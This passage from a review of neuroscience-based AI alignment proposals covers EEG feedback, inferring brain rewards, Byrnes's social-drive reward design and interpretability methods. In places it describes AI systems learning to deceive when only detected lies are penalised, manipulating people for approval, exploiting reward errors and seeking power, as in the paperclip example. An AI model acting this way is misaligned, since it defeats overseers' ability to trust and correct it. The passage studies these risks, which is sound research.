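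Other explanations are possible. Karpov and colleagues reduced each brain image to 1,024 regions, which may have blurred the patterns that distinguish moral judgments. Their best method used a single moment from each scenario, but a person's judgment may develop over several seconds. Much of the activity in such a scan comes from reading rather than judging. The models also predicted activity in regions involved in moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which the team had included as a control.

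The experiment doesn't show whether moral brain data could improve a model's judgment, because the tuning never made the models more like the brains. A useful next test would first match the 30% gain that Moussa and colleagues got with stories, then check whether the models' moral answers change.

### Zander's proposal for continuous feedback

Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology and co-founder of Zander Labs, wants to use people's brain signals while they talk to AI systems. He introduced the idea of the passive brain-computer interface, which detects a person's mental state without effort on their part. In a 2026 podcast interview, he called his field's work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem", according to Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*.

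One argument for training AI on brain signals is that human ratings give little detail. Gherman and Zander (2025) point out in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* that a rater scores a whole answer after reading it, and the score doesn't show which sentence was wrong or why. An EEG cap could in principle register a reaction to each word, which would give developers much denser feedback without asking raters to do more work.

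Gherman and Zander tested whether EEG can detect such reactions. They analysed recordings from 13 students selected for egalitarian views on race, gender, sexuality and social hierarchy. The students watched news clips and then read comments one word at a time, with the final word revealing the comment's moral position. A separate task used true and false factual statements. From a single reading, classifiers distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy and factual errors from correct words with 66%, but they could not distinguish moral agreement from disagreement. Training a chatbot would require that last distinction, since a word like "imprisoned" is morally charged whether the reader approves or not.

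In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier to recognise mental effort during arithmetic and another to recognise whether a cursor had moved the right way. They then applied both to people speaking with an AI. In a spelling game, measured effort rose as the words got harder, though the trend was statistically significant for only one of two people. The output of the second classifier, used to detect agreement, fluctuated throughout the conversation and showed no clear response to the words it was supposed to judge. The study, which Zander co-authored, had only four participants.

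### Brain signals as a reward

The first experiments that used brain signals to guide a machine involved simpler systems. In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, researchers used EEG to detect when people noticed a simulated robot making a mistake, then estimated a reward function from these detections. Three people trained the robot this way and three used a keyboard, too few to show which method was better.

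*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2026) applied a similar idea to image generators. Ten people each judged 130 generated images while wearing an EEG cap, and a classifier learned to tell "satisfied" from "unsatisfied" with 81% accuracy. In the live system, if the classifier detects that a person is dissatisfied with an image, a language model rewrites the request and the generator makes a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied users rose from 65% for first attempts to 92%. With the older Stable Diffusion XL, it rose from 3% to 28%.

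Some of that gain must come from having several attempts. A comparison with first attempts can't separate the value of the EEG signal from that of trying again, and a "no" button would have triggered the same rewriting. The system makes most sense for the people Zhang and colleagues had in mind, who can't press a button or type because of conditions such as motor neurone disease. The experiment left the weights of the generator and the language model unchanged, so it shows how a brain signal can steer a model's output, but not how to train a model on one.

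Another EEG study, *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs*, found that dissatisfaction with chatbot answers appeared early, as a brief drop in fast brain waves, while satisfaction appeared later, as a sustained rise in slow ones. The study proposes using these patterns in training.

### How much information the signal carries

Information theory gives a way to compare these signals with ratings. If a classifier chooses between two equally likely states and is right with probability $p$ in both cases, each reading provides

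$$I = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. A perfect classifier provides 1 bit and a coin toss provides none.

| Feedback on one item | Information |
|---|---|
| EEG, factual error or not (66% accurate) | 0.08 bits |
| EEG, morally charged or neutral (78%) | 0.24 bits |
| EEG, satisfied or unsatisfied (81%) | 0.29 bits |
| Choosing the better of two answers | Up to 1 bit |
| Rating on a five-point scale | Up to 2.3 bits |

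The figures for explicit feedback are maximums, because raters are inconsistent and don't use every point on a scale equally. Even so, one deliberate choice carries roughly as much information as three or four of the best EEG readings. A spoken comment carries far more. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate of about 39 bits per second for speech.

Zander would reply that EEG can provide a reading for every word. But most words in an answer are correct, so most of a weak detector's flags would be false alarms. Suppose a 200-word answer contains two false words and the classifier is 66% accurate on both true and false ones. It will flag one or two of the false words and about 67 of the correct ones. A majority vote among 25 readers would raise accuracy to about 95% if their mistakes were independent, but it would still flag about nine correct words, whereas one attentive reader could mark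 the two false words without EEG.

Mineault and colleagues set the same kind of test for their own proposal, arguing that brain data has to provide something behaviour can't, or more bits for the same money. Their benchmark is 10 bits per second, an estimated upper limit for many kinds of human behaviour. In their survey, implanted electrodes reached 13 bits per second when decoding speech, fMRI reached 7 when decoding text, and EEG reached 1.3 when people spelled words freely. One EEG method exceeded 16, but it requires people to look at flickering targets on a screen. In most of these experiments people were deliberately trying to communicate or perform a set task, so the rates don't apply to passive reactions.

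The strongest case for using brain signals is therefore that they could reveal information people can't or won't report. Nobody has yet shown that EEG can detect hidden distrust of an AI system, for example. A more modest use would be to identify raters who are tired or overloaded and give their ratings less weight. Mental effort is also the state that transferred best from the laboratory to conversation.

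### Quick reactions and considered judgments

Even a perfect brain signal might be the wrong one to train on. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the classifier worked best between one and two seconds before people pressed the button, so it was detecting a first impression. Many judgments that matter for safety take longer, such as deciding whether a medical recommendation is sound or whether a program contains a security flaw. Zander counts the delay in ratings as a weakness, but it also gives raters time to think.

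The brain responds to factual errors because they conflict with what the reader already believes. In one study that Gherman and Zander cite, Dutch readers reacted to the false statement that Dutch trains are white because they knew the trains are yellow. Someone who believed the trains were white would presumably react to the true statement. A chatbot rewarded for avoiding these reactions would learn to confirm people's mistakes, which is already a known problem with training on approval.

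For the same reason, brain signals can't help people supervise systems that know more than they do. If a mathematician can't see the mistake in a proof, their EEG won't reveal it. Longer recordings of people checking difficult work might still help by showing which steps a careful checker doubts. Such recordings are closer to the roadmap's idea of supervising a process than a stream of approval signals.

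### Privacy and manipulation

Zander's interfaces detect broad states such as effort or surprise, which Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals* distinguishes from thoughts or inner monologue. Broad states can still be revealing when someone else chooses what a person reads. The comments in Gherman and Zander's experiment concerned immigration, racism, gender equality and gay rights. If their classifier had been able to tell agreement from disagreement, it could have identified a reader's political opinions. Developers can't easily get the moral signal they want for training without also gaining this ability.

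The TED AI Show's *Can AI read your mind?* (2024) opens with an imagined office in 2035 where employees wear company earbuds that record their brain activity and track their stress. Zhang and colleagues ask for encryption, informed consent and safeguards against decoding private states. They also warn that automatic adjustment to people's preferences should not replace deliberate decisions.

Zander himself warns that social networks could exploit unconscious reactions to manipulate people, and he doubts that regulation alone would prevent it. The danger comes from the training method, because a system that learns to produce a particular brain response learns how to influence people, including in ways they would object to. People who rate answers can notice flattery and mark it down, but they can't correct an involuntary response in the same way.

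Developers could reduce these risks by recording only paid volunteers in laboratories and deleting the raw signals after training, but they would lose the continuous feedback from millions of ordinary conversations that makes Zander's proposal attractive.

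## Inferring the brain's loss functions and rewards

The roadmap's seventh proposal is to work out what the brain optimises, select the parts that make people considerate and cautious, and build those into AI systems. Brain signals of the kind Zander wants to use record individual reactions. A loss function or reward function would capture the goal behind those reactions, so an AI system that shared it might also respond well in situations nobody had recorded. For example, a robot that copies a person mopping up milk learns only those movements, but a robot rewarded for keeping the floor safe would also pick up broken glass.

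Mineault and colleagues illustrate the possible benefit with a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which takes apart the world, including the people who built it, for raw material. Rewards modelled on people's might prevent this in several ways. An agent that cared about others would avoid making them suffer, and one that explored cautiously would avoid drastic changes it couldn't undo. An agent whose rewards shrank as it collected more, as the pleasure of drinking fades once thirst has gone, would lose interest in further paperclips. This last safeguard might not be enough, because a machine satisfied with a thousand paperclips might still seize power to protect them.

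Like Sarma and Hay, Mineault and colleagues would ground an AI system's goals in neuropsychology. They would leave out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They also doubt that an AI system should have exactly the same goals as humans, because species that occupy the same niche tend to compete.

### Comparing brains with trained networks

To find out what a brain area has learned to do, researchers train networks on different tasks and test how well each network's internal activity predicts recordings from that area. If a network trained to recognise objects predicts the neurons better than one trained to judge distances, the area is probably optimised for something like object recognition. Networks trained to recognise objects do develop features like those in the brain's visual pathway, and networks trained to navigate develop units like grid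 cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Researchers have extended the method to hearing, smell, movement and language.

Mineault and colleagues asked whether the method is precise enough to identify the brain's actual loss function. They examined Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they match brain data. Ideally, researchers would use the ranking to build steadily more brain-like networks. But when they plotted visual scores on nine datasets against the order in which networks had joined the benchmark, they found that the scores had been flat for six years. AI systems often go from poor to near-perfect on other benchmarks in less time.

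They suggest three possible reasons:

- The networks are too alike. Engineers built most of them for practical tasks, and they have converged on similar features.
- The scores are too blunt. Researchers who ran billions of regressions between vision networks and brain data still struggled to make fine distinctions between loss functions.
- The scores are noisy. Apparently harmless changes to the scoring procedure can reorder the ranking, partly because researchers often fit far more weights than they have recordings.

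Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which people who spoke only English listened to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted the listeners' brain responses equally well. Since the listeners could not have been translating from German, the next-word network's success is not good evidence that the brain learns language by predicting words. Both tasks teach a network useful features of language, and those shared features probably explain why both networks predicted the brain responses well.

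A little algebra shows why this happens. Suppose two networks, A and B, have different loss functions but end up with features $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ that carry the same information, so that $\phi_B = M\phi_A$ for some invertible matrix $M$. If the weights $W$ predict the brain's responses from network A, then

$$\hat r = W\phi_A(x) = (WM^{-1})\,\phi_B(x)$$

and the weights $WM^{-1}$ make exactly the same predictions from network B. The loss function is then unidentifiable, meaning that the data fit several candidates equally well and more data of the same kind would not choose between them. Real networks never match this perfectly, but the remaining differences can be smaller than the noise in the scores.

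Outside knowledge can rule out some candidate loss functions. For example, networks trained without labels match the visual cortex about as well as networks trained on millions of labelled photographs, and no infant receives millions of labels. Mineault and colleagues also recommend choosing stimuli on which two networks make opposite predictions, then recording which prediction is right. They want researchers to test a much wider range of loss functions and check the best ones by manipulating neurons. In fruit flies, researchers have combined trained networks, a wiring map and such manipulations to trace the steps from sight to behaviour.

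Even if one candidate loss function clearly fit best, it would be of limited use for specifying an AI system's goals, because the method works best for the senses and movement. A loss function for vision could help a network see reliably, but it would not train it to be honest. Goals such as honesty depend more on the brain's rewards.

### Working back from dopamine signals

Reinforcement learning researchers write the reward prediction error, the gap that dopamine neurons signal, as

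$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here the animal moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and receives reward $r$. The value $V$ is the total reward the animal expects from a situation onwards, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The animal raises its value for $s$ if $\delta$ is positive, meaning things went better than expected, and lowers it if $\delta$ is negative.

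Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure $\delta$ from dopamine neurons and calculate the reward from it. Rearranging the equation gives $r = \delta + V(s) - \gamma V(s')$, so researchers would also need to know the values. Someone who recorded every prediction error from birth, and knew how fast the animal learned, could track each change in $V$ but still wouldn't know its starting point, so the reward would remain undetermined.

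To see why, assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation. Add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to every reward and subtract $\Phi$ from every value. The extra terms cancel:

$$\big[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \gamma\big[V(s') - \Phi(s')\big] - \big[V(s) - \Phi(s)\big] = \delta$$

Suppose a mouse walks from a corridor into a room and gets a drop of juice. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi = 1$ for the corridor and $\Phi = 2$ for the room. Two different accounts of the mouse's rewards then predict the same dopamine signal:

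| | Original account | Altered account |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the move | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 1.8 |
| Value of the corridor | 2 | 1 |
| Value of the room | 3 | 1 |
| Prediction error | 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7 | 1.8 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = 1.7 |

Because the two accounts predict identical errors, they also predict identical learning, so no later recording would distinguish them. Observing the mouse's behaviour doesn't help either. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding a term of this form to the reward, known as potential-based shaping, never changes which behaviour is best, whatever the environment.

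This ambiguity matters because the plan is to edit the rewards before copying them. Without editing, an AI system given either reward would have the same best behaviour. Suppose the recovered rewards include one for rising in status. The dopamine recordings can't show whether it is a genuine reward or only a shaping term. Deleting a genuine reward should make the AI system less interested in status, but deleting a shaping term changes nothing in the long run, because a capable agent will discover that status leads to other rewards.

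The ambiguity also matters if the AI system plans further ahead than the animal. Suppose the system's discount factor is $\gamma' = 0.99$ while the mouse's is 0.9. A shaping term that was neutral for the mouse then leaves a remainder of $-(\gamma' - \gamma)\Phi(s')$, which is $-0.09 \times 2 = -0.18$ each time the system enters the room. Engineers would have given the system a small penalty for entering the room, although the mouse has none.

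Unfamiliar situations can partly separate reward from expected future reward in dopamine responses. If an animal expects no future reward before or after moving from one situation to another, its dopamine response equals the reward itself. However, animals may be born with expectations, and researchers would need another way to distinguish these from innate rewards.

Real dopamine signals are also messier than the equation, varying between neurons and with the animal's internal state. Marblestone notes in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* that the fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different part of its learning centre. Averaging their signals into one number would lose most of what distinguishes one reward from another.

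### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what people or animals do and looks for the reward that would explain it. One common version assumes that a person is exponentially more likely to choose a course of action $\tau$ as its total reward $R(\tau)$ rises:

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{R(\tau)}$$

If someone with a free choice picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, the method assigns tea a higher reward than coffee, by $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.

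Rewards inferred from behaviour depend on assumptions about how rational people are. A smoker who wants to quit still buys cigarettes, and a method that treats purchases as good decisions will infer a large reward for smoking. An AI system built on that inference might buy more cigarettes. A reward of zero for everything also fits any behaviour, since every choice is then equally good. Existing methods work only on problems with far fewer situations than an ordinary day contains.

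Most studies infer a reward from behaviour and then look for matching brain activity. Mineault and colleagues recommend using the dopamine signal in the inference itself, which few researchers have tried. This would rule out some wrong answers, such as a reward that is always zero. With no reward, dopamine neurons would stop responding to unpredictable food once the animal had learned its surroundings, and they don't. But the dopamine signal can't settle the shaping terms, because it leaves the same ones undetermined as behaviour does.

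### Rewards that change and rewards that animals learn

The equation also treats reward as a fixed number that arrives from outside. In a brain, the reward is internal, and juice is only one of the things that trigger it. There are many rewards, including those for food, water, sleep, affection and recognition, and they change over a lifetime. Some are homeostatic, which means that they depend on how far the body is from its ideal state. If $D(h)$ measures how far body state $h$ is from that ideal, a simple homeostatic reward is

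$$r = D(h) - D(h')$$

A drink that reduces a mouse's water deficit from 5 to 2 gives a reward of 3, while the same drink gives a negative reward if the mouse has no deficit. Food is different because the body can store the surplus as fat, and the reward for eating never fully disappears. Mineault and colleagues mention the suggestion that this contributes to obesity where rich food is plentiful. Designers who hope human-like rewards will limit how much an AI system seeks would need to copy rewards that saturate, like the one for water.

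Homeostatic rewards also illustrate the identifiability problem. Instead of rewarding relief from thirst, a brain could impose a penalty for being thirsty, equal to $-(1-\gamma)D(h')$ at each step. The two schemes differ only by a shaping term with $\Phi = -D$, so they fit the same prediction errors and optimal behaviour.

People also respond to rewards that their genes can't specify, such as money. How the brain builds these from simpler rewards is an open question. Songbirds are the best-understood case. A young male memorises the song of an older tutor and then practises thousands of times. His dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note sounds better than expected and fall quiet when it sounds worse. The reward comes from cortical areas that compare the note with his memory of the tutor's song, not from food. When he sings to a mate instead, the same circuits suppress the error signals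 and leave the song as it is.

Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may learn cultural and aesthetic values similarly, with the cortex learning what to look for and passing the result to the older reward system. The songbird work succeeded partly because researchers knew what the bird was trying to sing and could record its tutor, but they have no equivalent recording of the standard a person tries to meet.

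### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes, a physicist by training now at the Astera Institute, thinks researchers should study the innate source of rewards instead of the adult values those rewards produce. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which he estimates at about 96% of the brain, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

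Byrnes avoids the adult cortex because he thinks it is easier to understand how the brain learns than what it has learned. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished* makes the comparison with an image-recognition network, where knowing how to train the network is far easier than explaining how the trained network works. The contents of an adult cortex reflect decades of experience, while the innate circuits are relatively simple and must contain whatever makes people social in the first place. Comparing adult brains with trained networks, as Brain-Score does, therefore looks for the brain's goal where Byrnes thinks it is hardest to find.

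Byrnes's theory has to explain how simple innate circuits can respond to complicated learned ideas. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of someone she admires feels ashamed, but no gene can specify which of her neurons will come to represent "admired colleague". He proposes that the brain contains many small learning circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, each trained to predict one signal of the steering subsystem. For example, an innate detector can respond to the sight of a large spider, but if it were the only source of the bad feeling, a person who closed their eyes would feel better even though the spider was still there. In his account, the feeling persists because a Thought Assessor has learned to predict the detector's response from the person's thoughts.

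*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of a paper Byrnes first published in 2024, applies this to social life. It combines innate visual detectors in the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure, with learning in the amygdala and signals that direct the animal's attention involuntarily. The detectors pick out other people, and the learning circuits connect these detections with what the observer is thinking. Eventually the mere thought of a friend in pain can trigger the same reaction as seeing it. In an earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes presented his examples as the kind of algorithm researchers should look for, not as accurate descriptions of the brain.

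Some recent findings fit the broad outline. Marblestone's Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if evolution had put most of its specific instructions there and left the cortex to learn, but the hypothalamus and brainstem also control hormones, breathing and body temperature, which could account for much of the variety. More specific evidence comes from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified hypothalamic circuits that make isolated mice seek company, and David Anderson's at Caltech, which found one that combines sexual drive with social contact to control mating.

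These results show that the hypothalamus contains social drives, as Byrnes predicts. They don't test his account of how a drive becomes attached to an idea, the part that would help engineers most. They also concern loneliness and mating, which are very different from honesty. Byrnes says his hypotheses need wiring maps and other experimental data, and Marblestone expects that refining them would take large mapping projects and several years. Their agreement is not independent, since Byrnes thanks Marblestone as a collaborator.

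Marblestone makes a broader case for looking at rewards, arguing that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored training signals. Evolution provided many intermediate rewards, which differ between species, because a reward for survival alone would come too late to teach an animal anything. Beavers might have one for picking up sticks and young squirrels one for acorns, while people attend to faces and voices. Marblestone wants AI researchers to copy the brain's way of teaching itself more than its particular goals.

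### Designing rewards from social instincts

Byrnes's recent work is mostly about what engineers should do with such knowledge. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically devotes a few paragraphs to choosing the reward and the rest to maximising it. He thinks neuroscientists who work on AI also overlook the choice of reward.

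His simplest example is a penalty for lying. Training can only penalise the lies that someone detects, so the penalty is for getting caught. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls rewards that depend only on outward behaviour or the state of the world "behaviorist", and argues that they will eventually teach a capable agent to deceive. Human social drives also respond to thoughts, so someone can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will ever discover. An AI equivalent would need tools that read the system's internal states and feed the result into its reward.

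Byrnes organises the main human social drives by how a person regards someone else and whether that person is thinking about them:

| Attitude to the other person | Reward from how they feel in general | Reward from how they feel about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: their happiness feels good | Approval: their admiration feels good |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good | Provocation: annoying them feels good |

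*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) proposes giving AI systems sympathy and approval and leaving out both drives directed at enemies. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because a powerful system that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin. Approval restrains sympathy in people by giving them a self-image to live up to and making them respect social norms and other people's wishes.

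Removing the drives towards enemies, which fill two cells of the table, may not be simple. Byrnes thinks that people understand others partly by briefly feeling what they feel, so a system without any spite might misread people who have it. He suggests that an AI system might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

A system that wanted people's approval could manipulate them into admiring it. Byrnes therefore puts more hope in another motive, the pleasure of understanding something. He thinks a person who hates being confused comes to admire others who get things right, and then takes pride in being honest and clear. He would like an AI system with this temperament to work out the risks of advanced AI and tell people the truth about them, even when they didn't want to hear it. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it is his favourite because the alternatives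 seem worse to him.

One unsolved problem is when to stop training the system's desires. If the reward keeps updating them, the system will eventually find and learn to exploit situations in which the reward is wrong. If the updates stop, the system's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old desires no longer mean what they did. Basing the reward on a reading of the system's thoughts doesn't solve this problem, because it also encourages thoughts that the reading misclassifies.

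### Would human rewards produce human values?

Even a complete and correct list of human rewards would not be enough to predict what an AI system with those rewards would want, because rewards shape values through experience and the resulting values can conflict with the rewards. Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try a highly rewarding drug because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the reward. In both cases, people act on their learned values instead of the reward. Most people would approve of these choices, but an engineer who had written the reward function would see an agent avoiding rewards and changing the reward function.

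An AI system would also have a very different life from a human's. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes calls this probably his biggest concern. Human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in a human society and has roughly as much power as those around it. These conditions may have to last for as long as the agent operates, and he doubts engineers could arrange this. *Alignment is social*, an abstract from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, supports this worry with a different argument. It argues that the basic problem for human societies is to get self-interested people to act for the good of others, and that methods built around individual preferences ignore how societies do this.

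Byrnes's main answer is that human-like rewards can produce good values, since at least a few people do turn out wise and kind. This is fair evidence that a solution exists, but those people all grew up among others who could praise and punish them. To test whether goodness survives without that check, he imagines an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that people with unchecked power often go badly wrong, and suspects that honesty depends on a slight fear of being caught. The optimist replies that people also act from pride, and may care what a fictional character or Jesus would think of them, neither of whom they could manipulate. Byrnes concludes that some motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if engineers set up the training in the right way, and he can't yet say how.

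Another reply is that an AI system's motives don't need to be especially human. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they only have to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous opportunities the system actually gets. This much lower standard weakens the case for using the brain as a model. If unfamiliar motives can be safe, developers might instil them through ordinary training and testing, without knowing anything about the hypothalamus.

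How useful this research is also depends on the kind of AI. Byrnes designs his rewards for a future system that learns continuously by trial and error, as he thinks the brain does. He acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain uses reinforcement learning, and that the answer depends partly on how broadly they define the term. He expects language models to reach a limit before they match people, but noted at the end of 2025 that they hadn't reached it. His argument about lying could still apply to language models if most of their ability came to depend on reinforcement learning, but his detailed designs for social drives would be much less relevant. Marblestone also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

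Byrnes plans to study personality next. He thinks people share the same innate drives in different strengths, and that this partly explains why some become honest and others don't. If he could link the strengths of these drives to character traits, engineers would have some idea of how strong to make each drive in an AI. But the people in such studies all live at human speed among others of similar power, so the results could not show whether the same strengths would work in an AI that is faster or more powerful than those around it.

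## Neuroscience methods for interpreting AI systems

Byrnes's plan to reward honest thoughts requires tools that can read an AI system's internal states. The roadmap's eighth proposal is to develop such tools by adapting methods that neuroscientists use on brains. The tools would provide a form of assurance, because an inspector could use them to look for dangerous tendencies that behavioural tests missed.

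The two fields face a similar problem. Evolution shaped brains, and training shapes artificial networks, to perform well rather than to be easy to understand. Both contain huge numbers of simple units whose joint activity produces complicated behaviour. But AI researchers have three large advantages:

- They can see every weight, whereas neuroscientists have complete wiring maps for only a few small animals.
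- They can read the activity of every unit without noise, and the same input produces the same activity each time. Recordings from mammals cover only a fraction of the brain.
- They can set any unit to any value, run the network again and see what changes. Neuroscientists can excite or silence neurons with light or electrodes, but they can rarely impose an exact pattern.

These differences limit which neuroscience techniques are worth borrowing. AI researchers don't need the many techniques designed to get reliable estimates from short, noisy recordings. Others describe activity that circulates in loops, whereas a transformer, the design behind most language models, passes information through its layers in one direction. Mineault and colleagues accept that AI researchers may already have adopted many of the useful ideas.

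### Methods for units, populations and interventions

Neuroscientists characterise a single neuron by finding the stimulus that excites it most, then varying one property of that stimulus and plotting the response as a tuning curve. AI researchers adopted this method almost unchanged. In an image-recognition network, they found a family of units that responded to curved lines, each responding most strongly to a different angle, and plotted their tuning curves. They then tested their explanation of how the units worked by writing the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, a kind of test neuroscientists can seldom run. The circuit reproduced the main findings.

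The method works less well on language models, where most units respond to several unrelated things. Estimates of the share of units that respond to only one thing range from 0% to 35%. Neuroscientists had the same problem in studying the brain, and during the 2010s many of them moved from studying single neurons to studying populations. They treat the activity of $n$ neurons as a point in $n$-dimensional space and study the shapes that the points form. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic found that one of the company's Claude models tracks the length of a line of text as a position along a curved path in such a space. The features it uses for this each respond to a limited range of lengths, much as place cells in the hippocampus each respond to a limited part of a room.

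Sparse autoencoders have the clearest descent from neuroscience. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a model to describe photographs with a large stock of small patterns, using only a few patterns for each picture. The patterns it learned resembled the edges that V1 neurons prefer. A sparse autoencoder does the same with a network's activity $h$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = Df, \qquad L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

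ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $D$ is a direction in the network's activity, called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in reconstructing $h$, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes using many features. Because there are more features than units, the method can separate concepts that share the same units. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and when researchers increased its strength, the model kept bringing up the bridge in conversations.

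Neurologists have long inferred what a brain area does from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged. AI researchers do the same by deleting units from a network, though redundancy in the network often hides the effect. In activation patching, a more precise method, researchers run a network on two inputs, copy the activity at one point from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. This method comes from the statistics of cause and effect rather than neuroscience, because neuroscientists cannot transplant activity between brains.

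Experiments like these have helped show how language models recall facts. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves many facts about Jordan, including his connection with Chicago, as soon as it reaches his surname. It picks out basketball only later.

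Representation engineering looks for one direction that corresponds to a whole trait. Researchers collect a network's activity on inputs that show the trait and inputs that don't, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Adding $v$ with a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait, and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it. The researchers who named the approach in 2023 used it to find a direction for honesty, which let them make a model more truthful or make it lie. They took their emphasis on populations of neurons from neuroscience, but subtracting one average from another is ordinary statistics.

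### The microprocessor test

Standard neuroscience methods performed poorly when tested on a microprocessor, even though engineers know exactly how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip, which ran early home computers and video games. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and applied the methods to its roughly 3,500 transistors.

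Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and found some that only one game needed. A neuroscientist might have called these Donkey Kong transistors, but a transistor does a small general job that any program can use. Some transistors also had tuning curves for the brightness of the pixel on the screen, but these revealed nothing about how the chip computes. The methods found real patterns in the data but did not recover the chip's organisation into parts such as registers and an adder.

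One reply is that games were a bad choice of behaviour, and that removing transistors while the chip added two numbers would have told the researchers more. Another is that AI researchers can do more than delete parts. A deletion that stops a behaviour shows only that the behaviour needs the part, but a precise substitution can test a prediction about what the part represents. AI researchers can also run their own version of the microprocessor test by building small transformers that carry out known algorithms and checking whether an interpretability method recovers those algorithms.

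In March 2025 Nanda's team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on a more practical test, detecting harmful requests. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a weighted sum of the network's activity that researchers train on labelled examples. The probes generalised better to kinds of request that were not in their training data, and the team moved effort away from sparse autoencoders.

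This result counts against using sparse autoencoders when engineers already know what they want to detect and can label examples of it, but the autoencoders may still help when nobody knows what to look for. In his 2026 commentary, Nanda calls them "useful and great but somewhat limited and flawed" and expects them to be more reliable for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

### Looking for a global workspace in Claude

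Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) used neuroscience to test a theory of consciousness in an AI system. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, starts from the fact that most of what the brain does is unconscious. The paper gives the example that while someone reads, their brain adjusts their posture and breathing without their noticing. The same person can describe a plan to go shopping, change it and reason about it. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared space from which many specialised brain processes can read it.

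In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the evidence from brains for global workspace theory, whose neuronal version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. When a faint stimulus becomes visible, brain activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself about 250 milliseconds later, which they call ignition. A stimulus at the threshold of visibility produces either the full response or almost none. The workspace also has a small capacity, so people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

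*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar properties in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study concerns how the model uses information and takes no position on whether it has experiences.

Gurnee and colleagues needed a way to find what the model was ready to put into words. At each word or word fragment (token), a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, $h_\ell$, which every layer $\ell$ updates. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to $h_\ell$ at position $t$ would alter the final layer at that position and every later one, averaged over 1,000 texts:

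$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying $J_\ell h_\ell$ by the model's output weights gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activity tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many texts is necessary to separate the tokens the model could output from those it happens to output in one passage.

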